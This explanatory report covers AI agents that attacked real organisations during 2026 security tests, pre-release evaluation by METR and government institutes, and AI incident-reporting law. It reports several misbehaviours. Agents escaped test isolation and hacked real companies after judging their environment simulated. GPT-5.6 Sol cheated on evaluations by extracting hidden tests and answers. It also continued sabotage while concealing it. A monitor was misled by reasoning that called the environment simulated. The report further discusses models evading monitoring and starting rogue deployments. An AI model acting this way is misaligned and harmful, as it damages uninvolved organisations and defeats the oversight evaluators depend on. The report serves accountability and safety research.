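These percentages are approximate. Language models graded most of the answers, and another Claude model played the outside systems in the longer reruns. Anthropic has more confidence in the differences between conditions than in any single figure.

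### What the tests before release had missed

Anthropic had never given its models a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. However, its tests had given a faint warning about Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other was trained without these exercises, among other changes, and did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose this second version because employees found it much more usable.

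Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the exercises. As with the GPT-4o update, people's clear preference for one version outweighed weak evidence of a problem. The alignment tests were too imprecise to establish that the second version was worse, but they did not establish that it was equally safe either.

The company has since added a simulated version of the incidents to its standard tests. In this test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when their reasoning correctly described the environment as simulated.

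Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better when it recognised a test, but these models may behave worse when they conclude that nothing is real. In the formula above, *q* would then be larger than *p*, and the test would exaggerate the danger. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that real behaviour is worse than a test suggests. The automated tester also actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in practice.

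A model's misjudgment can also mislead the software that monitors it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor probably caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it had caused.

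### Realism against containment

The intrusions affected organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. Sealing off the test environment from the internet protects them but may make the results less informative. An agent without internet access cannot look up a manual or download a tool as a human attacker would, and a bare environment may be easier to recognise as artificial. AISI accepted the risk of open access because earlier models had not behaved this way, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It is now building controls that limit what agents can reach while keeping the tests as realistic as possible.

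Some precautions take little effort. Evaluators can check that a fictional company does not share its name with a real one, which might have prevented the Google cases and one of Anthropic's. Anthropic also advises them to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the first instruction still applies, but the second sentence is false and may encourage the model to treat the real internet as a simulation.

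The timing of such a reminder also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic told it to stay within the task immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three steps earlier. Some of these runs lasted more than a thousand steps, so a single sentence at the start may not be enough.

Other precautions affect what the test measures. A monitor that ends a run at the first forbidden action prevents harm, but the evaluator won't learn what the model would have done next. Repeated reminders may also make a model behave better than it would for a customer who gives none.

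Difficult tasks create a similar conflict. Evaluators need them because capable models get full marks on easy ones, but agents that cannot find a permitted solution may look for a forbidden one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic's requirement that every task be solvable in principle would remove the broken tasks and keep the hard ones, but it would not prevent every case. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

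### Whether to blame the set-up or the models

Several critics blame these incidents mainly on a failure of ordinary security. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, argues that the outcome still depends on precautions known for three decades. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted access and disabled safeguards. Irregular likewise said that the model in the Meta case had not escaped from a secure environment.

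This explanation fits the Irregular cases well, since closing the connection would have prevented them, as Anthropic agrees. It is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents got past the isolation by finding unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The reruns of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 also suggest that such controls are not enough. A safe model would have stopped, but both models acted against real organisations when an open connection gave them the opportunity.

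Opinions also differ on how much the incidents matter. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* includes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting about its model's abilities, and the objection that the intrusions would not have happened without prompting. The idea that Anthropic was boasting fits poorly with its September report, in which it judged the models' behaviour more harshly than in its first report and admitted that earlier tests had missed the problem. The objection about prompting is stronger, because evaluators had told these models to hack something. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would attack anyone during ordinary use.

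The safeguards on released products make ordinary use safer still. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Anthropic calculated that the misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. These safeguards do little to make the tests themselves safer, because evaluators switch them off to measure what a model can do.

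OpenAI calls its case a "warning shot". So does *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI for six days and then wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). AISI is more cautious. It says the behaviour it saw was new and sustained, but that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

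Critics have also objected to leaving containment and disclosure to the companies. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such configuration errors "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping its case quiet for months. If Google first learned of the intrusions from Irregular in late July, it waited about seven weeks to confirm them. It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published a first account within about a week of discovering what had happened.

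## Outside evaluators and governments: who tests frontier models before release

For most of the 2026 intrusions, the public had to rely on the developer's own account of what its model had done. Outside evaluators can provide a second opinion by testing frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release. But the developer usually decides what evaluators may see and how long they have.

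### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2026), a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and published a short account on 26 June. OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had some safeguards removed. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

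METR does not say how many days it had for testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June, about five weeks before the card's date of 9 July.

METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measurement failed for GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

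The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the four tasks honestly if it had tried. The 70% figure is too high if the model could not have solved them honestly. Discarding the attempts also removes data on the hardest tasks, where METR already had the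 least data. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust.

METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Much of the evidence for this independent assessment therefore came from the developer.

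OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's evaluation before METR could publish it. The two informally understood that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

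### What the findings changed

UK AISI tested the safeguards on the same model over several rounds. OpenAI let it see the exact wording of the safety policy, as well as the reasoning and real-time verdicts of the software that monitors conversations. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work on many different forbidden requests) for cyberattacks. Developing one often took only hours.

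OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported and then released the model, although UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

That zero applies only to one known attack, so UK AISI's repeated success better indicates what the next skilled attacker would find. Real attackers would probably need longer because they cannot watch the safeguards at work.

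UK AISI also looked for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case when it gave the model ordinary research tasks. When it placed the model partway through an act of sabotage, the model continued in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it did not tell the user. During a separate hacking test with an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI published this on 9 July, nearly three weeks before the alert that exposed the more serious cases at AISI, so a pre-release test had given a small warning of the behaviour.

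METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment and told METR about them, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasts this with a result from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The new model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without writing it down.

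METR's argument works only if serious misbehaviour is as easy to see as cheating. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a test of this kind would be largely inconclusive whether a model misbehaved openly or behaved well. METR says checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

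### Ten business days

METR's reports on Anthropic's models show how little time evaluators have. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks. It received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR had the same ten days for Claude Mythos 5.1, but ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview.

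In June, METR had quickly tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but the model solved too many of them. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish a limit by testing alone. Ten days is too short for that, because an evaluator has to know how long people take on a task before using it to measure a time horizon, and a person working eight hours a day would need nearly nine working days to complete a single 71-hour task.

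The June test also focused on research and software ability. Mythos 5 was the model in most of AISI's problem runs, so a finding that it could not fully automate research did not show that giving it a hacking exercise was safe.

Evaluators can prepare tasks in advance and reuse them, but a developer's next model may solve those tasks too. More time helps evaluators most when they can follow a model through its development instead of first getting access to the finished version two weeks before release.

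### Government testing in the United States

Since 2024, governments have tested models before release. That year, the UK institute and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. The US body, which is part of NIST, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

By 2026, CAISI also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, news outlets reported limits on its public reports. A government test can still be useful if only the developer sees the result and can fix the problems found. But an unpublished result is of little use to a hospital choosing a model, or to researchers who want to know whether the test predicted anything.

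CBS News reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September. While such a framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether a test followed it or compare results from companies that say they used it.

Companies have also made their own promises. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge leaves much open, and the two best-known attempts to carry it out differ considerably.

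### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic described this access as employee-like and that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto.

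OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each with a narrower task, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is examining whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including cases the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

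Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, which include six weeks of access from early December.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | A separate, agreed subject for each, with access chosen to suit it |
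| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions | Apollo and Transluce will publish reports. Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information. METR can disclose that this happened and whether it mattered | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out. Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |
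| Payment | METR's September test of an Anthropic model was unpaid | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. It can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

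In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme does not meet Altman's commitment. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers have the same complaint. Altman defended outside review on the day of the announcement, saying that outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable".

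OpenAI calls the scheme a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027. The limited terms would be reasonable for a trial of a few weeks but harder to defend if they became permanent, particularly the ban on publishing results about internal models.

Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and the public will have to trust it to act on any that only the committee can read.

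### Access without evidence the public can examine

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure outside access produces useful results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of its first reports after the October announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers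 at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Readers of that report can see METR's judgement but cannot reproduce the reasoning behind it. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. If an evaluator is allowed to publish only its conclusion, readers cannot tell whether the missing evidence was central or trivial.

Access can nevertheless correct a developer's account. In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

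In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An estimate of 1.97 with any realistic margin of error cannot establish that the factor is below two.

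In an earlier review, METR found a more basic error in Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that research could speed up dangerously before AI automated all of it.

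METR still agreed with the conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been the only evidence. Its reasons for agreeing included its own evaluations and the absence of public reports, since the model's release, that the model had automated research in any key field.

### Evaluators who need the company's goodwill

An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may not get access to the next model. METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR let any participant withdraw before the end without public notice.

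METR also says that good relationships with companies influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a weak claim can be good practice, but METR says the relationships were part of the background to such decisions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, although these are among the things customers and regulators would most want.

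Letting companies leave a study quietly can also skew the published results. If five companies join and the one with the worst results withdraws, the report covers only the four with better results, and readers have no way to know about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened here, and an industry-wide report might not have existed without the option to leave.

Evaluators who refuse payment from developers avoid one source of pressure, but they still depend on developers for access. Accepting payment adds to that dependence, but large-scale evaluation will cost more than a few non-profits can easily raise. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

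Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and that there is no settled way to fund them yet. Accenture's position is further complicated because it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI.

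Goodfire's role at OpenAI is further still from an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count for much as independent confirmation that they are safe.

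### Models that nobody plans to release

A test before release can also come too late, because companies use new models internally for coding and research long before customers get them. Some models, such as the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, never go on sale.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model might also interfere with the training of its successor, and testing the successor's answers would not reveal this. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do after an alert.

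METR tried to assess this in its report on the four companies. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months.

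The study examined companies at a single point in time rather than at a product launch, so it could cover models that a release test would miss. However, it described the period from mid-February to mid-March 2026, and METR only tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year. Models change every few months, so an annual inspection could miss an entire generation.

Embedded teams should do better because they can observe training and internal use as they happen. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during internal use at OpenAI, and METR will examine partly trained versions of a model. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish the results. This restriction matters most for internal models, which the public cannot test for itself.

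### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences easier to see. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own claims. The fourth is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

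METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would be at the bottom of this scale, if it counted as an audit at all. The team at Anthropic could go further, because people with employee-like access can compare what managers say with internal records and what other staff tell them. But a company that controls the building and the computer accounts could still hide something from six visitors. No 2026 arrangement comes close to the fourth level.

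An auditor can honestly report that a company followed its written safety procedures without finding out whether the procedures work. If an auditor had checked only whether OpenAI completed its planned tests on the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the company might well have passed. The difference between checking that procedures were followed and checking that they work will soon have legal consequences. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, and the European code of practice has its own rule on external evaluators.

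In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed national legislation that goes beyond audits. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

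These proposals would address several objections to voluntary testing. A company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by refusing to be tested. The waiting period would begin before important internal use, which is usually before a release test starts, and would last roughly four to six times as long as the ten business days METR had for Anthropic's September models.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since large developers can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than smaller rivals can. But it concerns who writes the rules and whom they cover, and a legislature could respond by exempting smaller companies or paying for the tests itself. Amodei's plan also has a more practical weakness. Another 60 days would not have let METR determine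 whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270, because METR lacked a set of hard tasks on which the model could not cheat.

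## Incident reporting: what must be disclosed, and what the counts can show

People discover some failures only after a released system has hurt someone or nearly done so. In 2024, NIST found no formal channel for reporting such failures. Since then, reporting duties have taken effect in the European Union and California, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. Two public databases also collect cases, mostly from the press. The number of reports alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a product is.

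### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

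*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of AI incidents, including those used in databases and laws. The differences can affect whether a case is recorded or reported. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, and a pharmacist notices in time. The OECD would call this a hazard. The AI Incident Database would count it as an incident, because its definition includes near misses. The EU's AI Act would not require a report, because a "serious incident" under the Act has to involve actual harm. If the patient took the dose and nearly died, the case would meet all three definitions of an incident, but not California's, which mainly covers catastrophes and loss of control.

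What counts as one incident is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 could count as a single incident or as one for every user it harmed.

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended as a global benchmark. The criteria cover whether the AI system was a direct cause or only a contributing factor, whether people misused it or relied on it too much, how autonomously it acted, and which groups it affected. The European Commission's template requires less causal detail at first. The company identifies the product and its version, describes what went wrong and suggests a likely cause, then gives firmer conclusions in a final report. It also gives the date the incident ended, but the template doesn't specify whether that is the day the system was repaired or the day the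 harm stopped. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's, but the two forms would collect rather different data.

### How the databases find their cases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known incident databases. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on people to submit cases, usually news articles, and human editors then check and group them. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, and listed 1,460 incidents. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what a small group reads.

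The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its software processes news in four-day windows, so it may record a death and a lawsuit over that death months later as two events. The OECD's total is about six times the other database's, but the monitor has not necessarily found six times as many failures.

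Before a case can appear in either database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell somebody. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged to fit the definition. If 70% of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only about 12% of all cases would reach the database.

Some incidents are much more likely to be reported than others. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with credit-scoring software that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The software may harm far more people, but no single victim can see the pattern, and journalists may never hear of it.

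Incident counts can mislead even when a subject is well covered. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. A language model used to assess the AI Incident Database estimated two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two broad entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

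Incident databases can also prompt news coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, report that an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog described fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline referred to the post as a "study" that had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

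### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, and the code sets reporting deadlines for those that do.

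California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition of a reportable incident.

| | EU, Article 55 and the code | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
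| **What counts** | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same harms, without the code's addition | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same as California |
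| **How fast** | Without undue delay. Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| **To whom** | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
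| **What becomes public** | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Individual reports are exempt from the public records law. An anonymised annual summary is due from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| **Start** | August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 | Formally August 2026, but in practice later | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not name Article 73, so the reporting duty in that article formally applies. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so until they take effect the duty seems to cover no systems.

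The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

AI incident reporting rules might cover a hospital chatbot only in part. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a high-risk AI system that is itself a medical device needs a report only when it breaches fundamental rights. The rules for medical devices cover injuries and deaths, so a researcher who looked only at AI incident reports would miss them.

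The Digital Omnibus also changes who receives the reports. A company that builds both the model and the high-risk system will send its reports to the AI Office, which will pass the information to a national authority. Other companies report to national authorities, which must immediately notify the Commission. The Commission should therefore eventually hold reports from both routes, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

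Law firms disagree about which developers must report incidents in California. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) writes that the duty falls only on large frontier developers, which the law defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. ZwillGen writes that it falls on all frontier developers. The California Legislature's summary supports the broader reading, since it describes a reporting mechanism for any frontier developer. Members of the public can also use the mechanism.

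An early version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version, which Davis Polk dates to 27 March 2026, replaced that threshold with California's definition. It dropped a requirement for outside audits and kept the faster deadline, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the financial regulator has broad powers to make further rules.

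The EU and California both require incident reports specific to AI, and California's law, SB 53, was already in force in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with such a duty as of May 2026. That is true of general AI laws, but some places have reporting rules for particular kinds of AI, such as driverless cars.

None of these laws yet lets the public see how many reports companies have filed. California's first summary will cover only incidents that meet its narrow definition, and it will combine and anonymise them. It could therefore show a total of zero even if thousands of ordinary injuries had occurred. The press-based databases remain the main public record of such injuries.

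### Which duties the 2026 intrusions triggered

The security tests in which AI models broke into real companies' systems show how much these definitions can leave out. California's provisions on stolen weights and loss of control did not apply because nobody had died or been injured. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

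The remaining provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply to the agents that escaped from it. Even then, OpenAI would have to report the case only if the agents had used deceptive techniques against the company and this had materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue for or against a duty to report. The California duty doesn't cover the UK AI Security Institute or the testing company Irregular, because they are not frontier developers.

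The European code fits these cases better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act uses to mean planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. A laboratory test may not count as such a trial just because someone left an internet connection open. OpenAI's research model would have the strongest claim to the exemption because the company never intended to release it.

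Reporting deadlines also start on the day a company becomes aware of an incident. The Gemini intrusions of May, for example, became known only in late July. A company that seldom examines its test records may therefore take months to learn of an incident that it must then report within days.

Regulators have used broader powers to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

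The Next Web reported that the European Commission had by then asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the research exemption protects the companies. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Investigators can demand internal records that incident forms do not require, but these inquiries began only after the companies themselves had disclosed the intrusions.

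### From a count to a rate

The number of reports about a product depends on three things:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported.

An incident database shows only the total number of reports, which depends on more than a product's risk. Suppose that in one year people file 40 incident reports about product A, which has 400 million sessions, and 10 about product B, which has 20 million. B has five times as many reports per session as A, but a newspaper that ranked the products by number of reports would call A four times worse.

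That comparison assumes that people report the same share of incidents for both products. The true gap could be much larger or could disappear:

| Share of incidents reported | A's incidents per million sessions | B's incidents per million sessions | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents, for both | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Half of A's, a tenth of B's | 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| A tenth of A's, half of B's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

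The second row might apply if A were a well-known chatbot that journalists watch closely and B a little-known companion app. The third might apply if B's maker had put a "report a problem" button on every screen, since making reporting easier raises the count and makes a company look worse.

Chance matters less here than unequal reporting. With 40 and 10 independent reports, the 95% confidence interval for the fivefold ratio runs from about 2.5 to 10. More reports would narrow the interval but would not correct for the unequal reporting.

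Sessions may also be a poor measure of exposure, because a two-minute question about a recipe and a four-hour conversation with a lonely teenager each count as one session. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases linked to chatbots involve teenagers, and that platforms offering invented characters are popular with teenagers. Character.AI, the largest of these platforms, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, so the average risk across all chatbots could fall while the risk to teenagers on such a platform rose.

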